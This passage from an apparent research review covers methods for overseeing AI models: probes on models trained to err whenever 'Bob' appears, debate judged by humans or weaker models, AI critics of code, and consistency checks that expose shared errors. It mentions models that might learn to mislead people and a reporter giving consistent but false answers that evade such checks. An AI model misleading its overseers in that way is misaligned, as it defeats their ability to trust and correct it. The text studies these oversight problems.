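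In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on prompts without "Bob". On prompts with "Bob", the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful performance. This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent a right answer while giving a wrong one. However, the researchers created the mistakes themselves, on questions simple enough to label. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might store its knowledge differently.

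### Can debate or assistance extend human judgment?

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and could show the judge verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

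The benefit of debate may depend on the judge lacking information that a debater can quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally beat a single model arguing for one answer. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge was simply less able.

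Having copies of a judge discuss the answers seems less promising. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of one model discuss each pair of answers, the verdicts usually became less consistent. For a small Qwen3 model, the rate of conflicting verdicts on the harder pairs rose from 39% to 65%, although it fell for a larger model. Panels of different models that voted without debating were slightly more consistent than their best member.

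A model can assist human judges simply by pointing out possible mistakes for them to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize computer code. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts likewise found more errors after reading comments from GPT-5 and the first readers, but without an independent answer key, we can't tell how many of their changed judgments were corrections and how many were deference.

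A consistency check can prove that a model is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open-weight models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims in the same pair, they must have made the same mistake.

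Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check reveals those 6 shared mistakes but misses the other 4, where both models reject the true claim, because someone who doesn't know the facts can't tell such a response from a correct one. In the experiments, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in their written answers, depending on the dataset and method.

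Gorbett and colleagues also tried probes on the models' internal activity. With the probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, because the probes were more accurate, not because their mistakes were more independent. Training probes on both claims in each pair tended to make their remaining mistakes consistent, so the check couldn't detect them. The same problem would arise with the diamond. A reporter that predicts what people believe would say that the diamond is in the vault and that nobody has taken it, and those answers are consistent.
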